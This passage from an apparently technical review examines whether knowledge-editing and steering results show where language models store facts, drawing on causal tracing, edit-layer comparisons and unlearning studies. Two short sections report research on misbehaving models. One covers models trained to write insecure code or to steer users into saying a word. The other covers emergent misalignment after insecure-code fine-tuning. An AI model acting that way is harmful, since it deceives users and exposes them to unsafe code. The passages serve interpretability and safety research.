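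Late interventions can weaken even when they act at the position of the prediction. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) added one trained vector at every token, including that position, to try to reproduce the gains that several models had made from reinforcement learning. A vector at a low or middle layer worked well, but one near the output did worse, although it received gradients of similar size. Cai and colleagues then let the strength of the vector vary with the token, as a rank-one update does. This improved the result at all four late layers they tested, while a control with as many parameters but constant strength did not. They attribute the weaker late results to having too few layers left to turn one fixed vector into different effects in different contexts. The token-dependent strength of a rank-one update can make up for some of this.

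### How much a single rank-one update can do

If later layers do most of the processing, a rank-one update should be able to install more than single facts. Researchers have tested this with adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen weights. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a product of two thin matrices to $W$. At rank one, the matrices are a column and a row, as in ROME, except that both are learned from many examples.

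Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used a rank-one adapter on the output matrix of one MLP layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. They trained models on a behaviour without ever describing it to them, and then tested whether the models could describe it. One model learned to pick risky gambles, a second to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to make the user say a target word ("ring" or "spring"). The scores are the shares of responses in which the model described its own behaviour correctly:

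| Intervention | Risky gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter, one MLP layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One trained steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The single-layer adapter matched the full set on the first two tasks and fell somewhat short on the word game. It was at layer 19 in Gemma 2 9B, layer 6 in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and layer 16 in Gemma 2 27B. The Qwen result does not show that layer 6 had been storing the sentence "I write insecure code", because the sentence was not true before the training.

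Bozoukov and colleagues report only the best single layer for each task, which favors the single-layer adapter and doesn't show how many other layers would have worked. Two other experiments compared layers. For the risky choices, Wang and colleagues found that an adapter on any one layer from about 20 to 30 did as well as adapters on all layers, though these adapters had rank 64. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a steering vector for mathematical reasoning at one layer at a time. Vectors at most layers improved on the starting model. Several matched a set of vectors at all layers when the model always chose its most probable next word, but none did otherwise. "Almost any layer" therefore fairly describes where an intervention has some effect, but getting the full effect from a single layer is harder, at least for broad skills.

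An update can contain even less information and still improve a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems while adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. They report a rise from 76% to 91% correct. The gain may be smaller, since their table for a different training set-up gives 88.2% for the same untrained model and 91.8% for the trained one. The 13 numbers scaled fixed matrices that came partly from the model's own weights, and the update reached many layers, so this was not a single-layer edit. But because 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics, the result shows that a tiny change can bring out abilities the rest of the network already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) draws the same conclusion from trained steering vectors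 that matched the performance of fully fine-tuned models, and describes reinforcement learning as amplifying skills latent in the pretrained network.

Limiting an update's rank can push it towards using what the model has already learned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and measured emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour on questions unrelated to the training data. It appeared in 3.4% of responses after training with low-rank adapters and 0.3% after fine-tuning all weights on the same data. The low-rank updates moved the model's activations towards an existing direction for misaligned behaviour, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. They argue that an update with little capacity lowers its training loss by using a broad persona the model already has, which an update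 with more capacity does not need to do. Their adapters covered all linear layers, and they studied one family of models, in some cases with a single training run per condition. If their explanation is right, the success of a small update depends heavily on mechanisms elsewhere in the network, and the form of the update affects which ones it uses.

A rank-one update is not enough for every kind of change. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, recovered 73% to 90% of the gain that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct made on reasoning benchmarks from full fine-tuning, but they needed 448 rank-one adapters, seven in every layer. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that when a 3-billion-weight model was taught multi-step procedures, such as handling a travel booking, the changes to its weight matrices had a mean effective rank of 888. Keeping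 only the 128 strongest components of each change captured 42.5% of it, and less than a third in the MLP layers. Editing a fact triple is easier because it needs only one new association for one name, and the model already has a representation of the object, such as Rome.

### Does selectivity show storage?

Defenders of the storage claim can accept all this and still object that their evidence was step 3, not the edit's success. In that step, the edit survived rewording and the model still placed the Louvre in Paris. Meng and colleagues take this view, writing that inserting a fact with both properties would demonstrate a fine-grained understanding of how the model stores associations.

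Since $s(q) = b^\top q / b^\top k$ and ROME sets $b = C^{-1}k$, the switch depends only on the keys, not on $W$. If we replaced $W$ with zeros but kept the layer's inputs the same, the edit would affect the same keys to the same degree.

In the toy model from the previous section, where layer 12 supplied Paris's 12 points, an edit at layer 18 added 20 points to Rome. Suppose a reworded prompt produces a key with a switch value of 0.95, and the Louvre's key has a switch value of 0.05. For the reworded prompt, Rome gets 19 points against 12 for Paris, and the model answers "Rome". For the Louvre, Rome gets 1 point against 12, and the answer remains "Paris". The edit works on the reworded prompt and leaves the answer about the Louvre unchanged, even though layer 18 never stored the original fact.

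The new vector is present at "Tower" whether the question is about the city or the height. If the edit changes the model's answer about the city but not its answer about the height, it is because the vector points in a direction that later layers use for the city and mostly ignore for the height. The penalty $D(z)$ in the search for $v$ favours such directions, and again the later layers determine which directions are available.

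Selectivity shows that the layer's input reliably identifies the Eiffel Tower and distinguishes it from the Louvre. It doesn't even show that the activations carry the fact, because a layer can receive "Eiffel Tower" before any layer has retrieved the city.

The remaining argument for storage in the middle layers is that Meng and colleagues found edits most selective there, near the peak of the tracing effect. The three conditions could produce this peak in selectivity without any storage there. In early layers, the key may not yet combine all the tokens of the name, and in late layers few attention layers remain to carry the change. Middle layers have neither problem. Testing this explanation against storage would require measuring how distinct the keys are at each layer and checking whether that accounts for the peak in selectivity.

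Results in the same paper's appendix suggest that the best layer depends on the editing method. Meng and colleagues tuned two kinds of fine-tuning that change one MLP layer's output matrix, using 50 CounterFact records and taking neighbouring facts into account. For GPT-2 XL they chose layer 1 for ordinary fine-tuning and layer 0 for a version that limits the size of each weight change, compared with layer 18 for ROME. For GPT-J they chose layers 21 and 0. If selectivity marked the layer where a model stores its facts, different ways of editing the same matrices should favour the same layer. The disagreement doesn't rule out storage in the middle layers, because the sample was small and fine-tuning is cruder than ROME, but it suggests that the peak at layer 18 is partly a property of ROME.

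## Comparing edits across layers with causal tracing

If the storage claim is right, the best layer to edit should change from fact to fact as the tracing results do. Hase and colleagues tested this by measuring every layer's tracing effect for a fact, then editing that fact at one layer at a time, starting from the original weights each time. They then checked whether the tracing effect predicted edit success across combinations of fact and layer.

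Hase et al. (2023) used GPT-J and about a tenth of CounterFact. A fact the model doesn't know has no location to find, so they kept only the 652 facts for which the correct object appeared within the first 36 tokens of GPT-J's continuation. They edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, which was chosen from averaged causal traces.

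For the traces, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and gave each layer the largest effect they found at any token. For the edits, they used the rewrite score, which for a change from Paris to Rome is

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{Rome}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{Rome})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{Rome})}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 2% to 99% scores 0.97/0.98, or 99%.

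### Edit success did not follow the traces

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. With 652 facts, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this far from zero, but the tracing effect accounts for under 2% of the variation in scores. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. It was also only −0.006 at layer 6 when Hase and colleagues used the original measures of Meng and colleagues, so the negative sign probably means little.

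They then pooled all the layers and fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. A regression's $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for.

| What the regression uses | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer received the edit | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The first regression predicts each layer's average score, regardless of which fact is edited. Its predictions are off by 0.02 on average, while predictions from the tracing effect are off by 0.21. Adding the tracing effect to this regression raises $R^2$ by 0.1 percentage points.

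The 0.947 comes almost entirely from the last layer, where ROME fails because of the architecture, and not from large differences among the other layers. The reported errors imply that the scores had an overall standard deviation of about 0.32. If edits scored 0 at the last of the nine layers and 0.98 at the other eight, that contrast alone would give a standard deviation of 0.31.

For reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, the trace explained almost none of the variation in edit success that the layer left unexplained. The layer explained 27.9% of the variation for reworded prompts, and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%. For neighbouring subjects, the two together explained 1.5%. A defender of the storage claim could object that nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeds, so the main success scores vary too little for a trace to predict. Hase and colleagues had also tuned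 the editing methods to score no higher than 99%, to limit damage elsewhere. But the objection doesn't apply to the other two measures, where most of the variation was left for the trace to explain.

Meng and colleagues compared averages, which hid this mismatch. Suppose that some facts trace to layers 1 to 3, many to layers 4 to 9, and others to layers 16 to 20, roughly as Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J. The average trace is then strongest in the early-to-middle layers. If edits at layer 6 happen to work well for all of these facts, the average trace and the average edit point to the same region, even though the edit works just as well for a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18.

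Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways, and the result barely changed:

- With GPT-2 XL, edited at 14 of its 48 layers, the trace again added almost nothing.
- On ZSRE, a dataset of questions instead of sentences to complete, the layer explained 79.5% of the variation in rewrite scores and the tracing effect 4.2%.
- With windows of ten layers instead of five, or with tracing effects from the subject's last token only, the conclusions were the same.
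- They replaced causal tracing with zeroing, in which they set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in five layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability disappeared. This comes closer to testing whether the model needs those layers, and it did not predict edit success either.

They also considered whether most facts are spread so widely that every edit changes a layer holding part of the fact. To test this, they picked out the 74 facts with concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large as the peak's. For these facts, the edit layer explained 92.7% of the variation in edit success, the trace explained 2.0%, and both together explained 92.9%.

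This check is weaker than it looks because the 74 facts may include few of the kind that the storage claim describes. If a single MLP layer in the middle of the network supplied the whole answer, all five windows containing that layer would show its effect. The peak would then have four strong neighbours, and the criterion allows only three. The 74 facts are therefore more likely to be ones that need several adjacent layers together, or ones whose traces peak near the ends of the network, where the windows are cut short. The subset still shows that a narrow trace doesn't help to predict edit success.

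### Making the edit more like the trace

ROME is usually used to install a false answer, whereas tracing measures how well a state restores the true one. Tracing might therefore predict edit success on a task more like restoring the true answer. Hase and colleagues tried four such tasks in addition to the original, which they call Error Injection. They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its update over several layers, here five), fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. The table shows their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the largest increase in $R^2$ for the rewrite score that tracing gave under any of the four methods.

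| Task | What the edit has to do | Most that tracing added to $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise blurs the name | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more probable although noise blurs the name | 3.2 points |

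The strongest evidence against a link between editing and storage comes from erasing and amplifying facts, because one might expect weakening an old fact to require finding it, even if a new fact can go anywhere. With ROME, the choice of layer explained 85.7% of the variation in how well erasure worked, and causal tracing added nothing measurable.

Only Fact Forcing showed a clearer relationship, and only with fine-tuning. For five-layer fine-tuning, $R^2$ rose from 63.4% to 66.6%, a gain far too large to be chance. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the noise, because Amplification has the same target and objective but uses a clean name. The trace was therefore informative about editing when the edited model also had to work from a noisy name. This seems to reflect how the model recovers from noise, which need not have much to do with where its weights store the fact. Even for Fact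 Forcing, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than using the trace to choose a layer.

### What the scores imply for the likelihood ratio

If we treat 99% as the success rate at the layer that stores a fact and 96% as the rate at other layers, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. A successful edit would then raise the probability that the edited layer stores the fact from 25% to 25.6%.

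These inputs are only stand-ins, because nobody sorted the layers by where each fact was. Layer 6 got the higher score because it is ROME's default and because Hase and colleagues tuned the methods there, and some facts may well lie in the layers that scored 96%. A rewrite score also isn't a success rate. An average of 96% could mean that every edit gave "Rome" a probability of about 96%, or that 4% of the edits failed completely.

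We can put a limit on how much this matters. We count an edit as a success if its rewrite score is above 50%, which guarantees that the new answer is the most probable one. If the average score at a layer is 96%, at most 8% of the edits there can have failed. Suppose the layer stores half of the facts and, as the storage claim implies, all the failures are among the other half. Edits of facts stored elsewhere would still succeed at least 84% of the time, so the likelihood ratio could be at most 1/0.84, or 1.19. The exact value is unknown, but it can't be large for these layers of GPT-J unless a single layer stores nearly all the facts. In that case, too few facts would be stored elsewhere to measure how often edits of them succeed.

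The ratio is small because edits work at nearly every layer, so it would stay small even if all the traces were wrong.

### Why edits succeed where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit overrides what other layers have contributed, but they also raise a difficulty with this idea. Earlier research had found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. This difficulty seems smaller for ROME. A swapped layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its outputs go to layers that were trained on different inputs. ROME instead optimizes a new vector for whichever layer it edits, so the vector suits the place where it enters.

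Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, used a ROME edit at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. They then converted the residual stream after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In the unedited model, "South" reached the top only at around layer 42, but in the edited model "Germany" was at the top by layer 24. Causal tracing would have pointed to layer 7 for this edit, and editing there gave similar results. If the edit had merely changed the value of a stored fact, the new value should have surfaced at about the same depth as the old one. Its early appearance looks more like a strong new signal, although this is a single fact.

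Another reading is that tracing and editing answer different questions, so the experiment doesn't discredit tracing. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with drawing attention to MLP layers at the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. They add that this evidence also compares averages, and that checking fact by fact whether tracing picks the best token to edit would give stronger evidence.

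The two readings fit together, and both leave the storage claim without support from editing.

### Weaknesses of causal tracing

Tracing may also point to the wrong layers. The correlation would then be near zero even if edits worked slightly better where the model stores a fact. Several choices in the tracing method make this error plausible.

Causal tracing results depend on how the subject is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler corruption, replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, so that the model processes an ordinary sentence with a different answer. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token. With noise, the tracing effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which nearly vanished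 with replaced subjects. Over a range of window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks mechanisms in the model as well as hiding the subject, because such inputs did not appear in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some of the model's attention heads find the right name and copy it. On clean sentences, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name, but when Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. When they replaced the name instead, the heads worked normally and copied the other name. They then restored the signals that determine where these heads attend, which recovered the answer completely after a replacement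 but only about halfway after noise.

They don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing tokens gave sharper peaks than adding noise. But the location of a fact shouldn't depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt.

The number of layers restored at once, called the window size, has a similar effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring each window with the sum of the effects of restoring its layers separately. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Restoring a window may keep corrupted information from passing between its layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone.

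Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a case where tracing windows of several layers made facts appear to have a location. They studied LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. With ten-layer windows, the effect had two peaks, at layers 0 to 8 and at layers 18 to 25. When they examined one layer at a time, the later peak was a sum of many small contributions, and no MLP layer in either region had an effect above about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the answer. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together gave an effect of 0.78, and adding the attention output of layer 0 raised it to 0.94. In this model the early layers supply the answer jointly, so the question of which one holds the fact may have no good answer.

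The choice of measure can also change which tokens seem to matter most. Most traces report the change in the right answer's probability, but Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one. In their traces with noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the total at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference.

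Finally, the trace can change with the wording. For the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues found the strongest effect at layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". They tried only a few facts and present this as an observation to follow up. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. In three models, a rule traced to earlier layers when the prompt gave its formula or description than when it gave an instance of the rule. The model may use different weights for different wordings, which would be consistent with Elhelo, Globerson and Geva's results on question formats. In that case, a claim about which layer stores the fact holds only for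 a particular wording. If the model uses the same weights for every wording, the trace is at fault, and a single trace can be several layers off.

Hase and colleagues used noise, probabilities and five-layer windows, so their traces share these weaknesses. A trace that replaced the subject instead of adding noise might predict edit success better. Their zeroing check helps only partly, because Zhang and Nanda's concern about unfamiliar inputs also applies to ablations such as zeroing. But discounting these traces would do little to defend the storage claim, because it would also weaken step 1 of the argument from a successful edit. That step relies on the same kind of trace, with the same noise and even wider windows.

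### The best layers to edit in later models

Hase and colleagues name three limits of their study. They tested facts using short English prompts from two datasets, and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Their two models had at most 6 billion weights, and larger models may not follow the same pattern. They also used particular methods of locating and editing facts, all at the level of whole layers. Later research has tested some other models and methods.

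Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited 500 CounterFact facts at a time with MEMIT and tried every window of four neighbouring layers. They scored each window by how often the model produced the new answer to the original and to reworded prompts. The best windows, counting layers from 0, were:

| Model | Type | Best layers to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Predicts the next word | 1–4 |
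| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 4–7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Predicts the next word | 7–10 |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 4–7 |

All four best windows are in the first half of the network, but the best window in one model can be a poor guide to the best window in another. Dream's best window differs from Qwen2.5's, even though Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

Park and Jo compared these results with causal traces and found a close match in only one of the two models. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across the layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because tracing effects faded after the early-to-middle layers while edits kept working in later ones. Two other ways of locating the fact, one based on gradients and one on removing MLP outputs, agreed closely with tracing in both models. The mismatch in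 Dream is therefore hard to attribute to causal tracing alone, and Park and Jo take it as a reason to choose layers by testing edits directly. The LLaDA correlation is the best result for tracing in this literature, but like the match Meng and colleagues found, it comes from averages over different sets of facts, so it doesn't show whether an individual fact is easier to edit where its own trace peaks.

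They also found that in DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, tracing effects were strongest at the first token of the subject's name, but edits worked best at the last token.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested how much worse edits are when every fact is edited at the same layer. They used a corrected version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. They also tested the layer that causal tracing picks. The scores measure how accurately the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. WikiBio consists of longer texts.

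| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer for all facts | Layer picked by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.942 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The first two columns have an advantage, since Datta and colleagues chose those layers after seeing the results. Still, on CounterFact, using one layer for every fact does nearly as well as choosing a layer for each fact, and on WikiBio, tracing misses good layers by a wide margin. They propose using gradients to pick the layer instead, by measuring how closely the weight changes that would strengthen the old answer align with those that would strengthen the new one at each layer. On GPT-2 XL this usually gave better edits than tracing, though the average gain in their overall score was only about 2%.

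They also report that edits worked better at layers chosen by tracing than at random layers. This is compatible with the findings in GPT-J. Tracing may find a region of the network that is good for editing on average without helping to decide which layer to edit for a particular fact.

Their comparison with random layers gives another rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. On ZSRE, edits at three random layers had an average accuracy of 85% in GPT-2 XL, 96% in Llama-2-7B and 82% in Gemma 3 12B. At the layers picked by gradients, accuracy was 99%, 96% and 95%. The ratios run from about 1.01 to 1.16, and from 1.11 to 1.38 for reworded questions. The choice of layer matters more here than in GPT-J, perhaps because some of the random layers were near the end of the network. Even so, a ratio of 1.38 is far below the 27 needed to reach even odds in a 28-layer model.

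Choosing layers separately for each input doesn't seem to gain much either. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers picked by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen per input. Choosing per input did slightly worse than tracing on the basic test of generalisation (91.1% compared with 93.3%) and slightly better on a harder one. The edits came from a trained editing network that changes several layers, which may be why editing the last layers worked at all.

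Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing method that selects the six neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect peaks at layer 4, close to the best window that Park and Jo found in Llama-3-8B by trial and error. Tracing is useful to an engineer if it points to a layer near a good one, regardless of why it does.

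Datta and colleagues found that the best layers to edit differ between models but hardly between datasets. This could be because edit success depends on the network's general structure, such as where the subject's key becomes distinct and how many attention layers follow. It could also be because each model keeps nearly all its facts in the same few layers. The spread of traces in GPT-J is evidence against the second explanation, but only as far as we trust the traces. Editing every layer in turn can't distinguish between these explanations, because under both, the same layers would work best for every fact.

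## Repeating the edit at randomly chosen places

An experimenter can estimate how often edits succeed at the wrong place by editing randomly chosen places. Suppose a trace or probe has flagged a place in the model, and an edit there works. The experimenter then picks other places of the same size at random, makes the best edit possible at each, and compares the results. If the random places do just as well, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the successful edit gives no reason to prefer the flagged place. The control works for layers, sets of neurons or any other part of the network.

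The comparison has to use the best edit for each place. Otherwise, a failed edit could mean either that nothing done there could change the answer or that the editing method suits that place badly. Wang and Veitch found a case in which a better editing method removed a large difference between flagged and random places.

### Steering a model towards true answers

Their test concerned truthfulness in general rather than one particular fact. They used Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The attention part of each layer in Alpaca-7B consists of 32 heads that work in parallel, so the model's 32 layers have 1,024 heads in all.

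Wang and Veitch began with inference-time intervention (ITI), a published steering method. ITI trains a probe on each attention head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, it computes the difference between the average outputs on true and false answers, and adds a scaled copy of this difference to the head's output while the model writes. The main score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not do well by declining to answer.

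The control applied the same procedure to 16 randomly chosen heads and was repeated 16 times with new random draws. The flagged heads scored higher, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. From this result alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the flagged heads had passed the control.

But ITI computes its steering vectors from the same activations that the probes use. Where a probe does badly, the difference between the two averages may be mostly noise, in which case ITI adds a nearly arbitrary vector. The probes therefore tend to pick out the heads for which ITI has a good vector. Another vector might work just as well at a random head, but ITI's method can't find it.

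### Confining an optimised edit to chosen heads

Wang and Veitch found better vectors by training them. Let $o$ be the outputs of a layer's 32 heads joined end to end, and let $U$ be the matrix that turns $o$ into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. A rank-one adapter replaces $U$ with $U + c\,a^\top$, which adds $(a \cdot o)\,c$ to the stream. As in ROME, the row $a$ determines when the edit takes effect, and the column $c$ is the vector it adds.

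The adapter in this form acts on the whole layer, because no part of $c$ belongs to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore wrote $c$ as $Ud$, where $d$ has one block of 128 numbers for each head:

$$U d = \sum_h U_h\, d_h$$

Here $U_h$ is the part of $U$ that handles head $h$. Setting $d_h$ to zero for every head outside the chosen set leaves a vector that the chosen heads could have written. This restricts only what the edit writes, and the switch $a$ can still respond to all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit "at one head" can depend on the others.

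They trained the adapters on 6,560 pairs of a true and a false answer to the same question, using a preference objective called IPO. With $\pi_0$ for the original model's probabilities, $\pi$ for the edited model's, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the true and false answers, each pair contributes

$$\left[\log\left(\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} \Big/ \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

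The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the model's preference towards the true answer. Training moves it only as far as a fixed target set by $\tau$.

When the adapters could edit every head, they gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI. Wang and Veitch treated this as the best result that tuning the full model could achieve, although the adapters changed only the attention output matrices. Optimised edits at the 16 flagged heads did about as well, and in many cases so did optimised edits at the same random sets that had failed under ITI. So the tiny p-value had measured how well ITI suited the flagged heads.

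### One head out of 1,024

Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test with single heads. They picked 24 at random and optimised an edit at each. Five of these edits worked as well as tuning all the heads, and none of those five heads had a high probing accuracy.

Five out of 24 is 21%, which would mean that about 210 heads in the whole model are good enough alone. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430. At 21%, a random set of 16 heads has a 98% chance of including at least one of these heads, which may be why the random sets did so well.

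If truthfulness is located in one head, that head must differ from the others, and a test that a fifth of all heads pass can't show the difference. Suppose that exactly one head held truthfulness, that editing it always worked, and that 21% of edits to other heads worked too. If an edit then succeeded at a head chosen without other evidence, the probability that it was the right head would rise from 0.1% to only about 0.5%.

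Many heads may hold a copy of the fact, but then it would have no single location. The edits don't support this explanation, since they would also succeed if none of the heads held the fact and later layers simply responded to the added vector.

### How far the result carries over to facts

Truthfulness is a tendency that applies to every question, whereas a fact triple concerns one subject. An edit that makes a model more truthful does not have to leave neighbouring facts unchanged, and it may be easier to make at many places. The experiment also changed attention outputs in one model, while ROME changes MLP weights.

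This last difference may matter a lot. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models and tracked which components each task depended on. The set of attention components changed much more than the set of MLP components. They argue that methods that locate components before updating them seem to work largely because researchers test them on knowledge tasks, where MLP layers dominate. If they are right, Wang and Veitch's flagged places were less likely than usual to be special, because they were in attention components.

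Wang and Veitch conclude that edits by themselves can't provide evidence for localisation, whatever the behaviour. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that an edit can be as good as possible and still provide no evidence about location. It doesn't show how often this happens with facts in MLP layers.

### The same control on factual memories

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the control on unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular information. They used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. The models had to forget 10% of these and keep the rest. In each model, they updated only 10% of the columns of the MLP output matrices, where each column belongs to one neuron. They chose the columns using three published methods in one set of runs and at random in another.

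Making a model forget something usually damages its other abilities, so the comparison used two measures of this trade-off. The first is the area under a curve that plots retention against forgetting. The second is a forgetting score, measured when general ability has fallen to 95% of its starting level. Higher is better on both.

| Columns updated | Llama 3.1 8B: area | Llama 3.1 8B: forgetting | OLMo 2 7B: area | OLMo 2 7B: forgetting |
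|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Picked by activation | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| Picked by MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| Picked by WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random columns scored best on every measure, though sometimes by a small margin. The three methods might have picked the wrong columns. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues trained models on the facts to be kept, then taught them the remaining facts while allowing only a random 10% of the columns to change, so they knew which columns had learned those facts. They then tried to remove those facts by updating either these columns or another, non-overlapping random 10%.

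Four unlearning methods, two models and two measures give 16 comparisons. The true columns scored higher in nine and the random columns in seven, and no p-value was below 0.3. This rules out a large, consistent advantage for the true columns, but with five runs per condition it doesn't prove that the true and random columns are equally good.

This can happen because an MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, so changing some columns can cancel what others contribute. Lee and colleagues tested this by training the chosen columns until each MLP layer's output resembled that of a model that had never learned the facts. Random columns could match it about as closely as the true columns. When random columns are trained, the true columns remain unchanged, and a different test, such as briefly retraining the model, is needed to find out whether the fact can come back.

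However, both sets of columns were scattered across every layer, so the result is more relevant to the idea that a fact has its own set of neurons than to the idea that it has its own layer. Lee and colleagues also caution that facts taught to a restricted set of columns may not behave like facts learned in ordinary training.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also found that the place where a fact is stored can differ from the best place to intervene, though they didn't test randomly chosen places. They put synthetic facts into known sets of parameters, and a score designed to find the right set did so almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the set that held the fact was the better one to update for only 17 of 36 targets. Updating a low-rank adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36, even though the fact was stored elsewhere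 for about half of them. The best places also depended on the unlearning objective. Two closely related objectives, given the same budget, selected sets of parameters that overlapped by only about 14%.

### Cases where the flagged place wins

The best evidence for editing at flagged places comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which changed facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It fine-tuned only the MLP layers that appeared to add information about the subject to the residual stream. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers after which a probe's accuracy in identifying the sport rose fastest. The controls included randomly chosen components and MLP layers, and most conditions had the same number of trainable parameters.

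When Guo, Syed and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, the model gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions over 40 points more often after edits to these lookup layers than after edits to the other places. On CounterFact, too, edits to the lookup layers held up best when questions were reworded or made multiple choice. Edits to places found by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. They conclude that how one locates a fact matters, and that localisation can help when it identifies the lookup stage.

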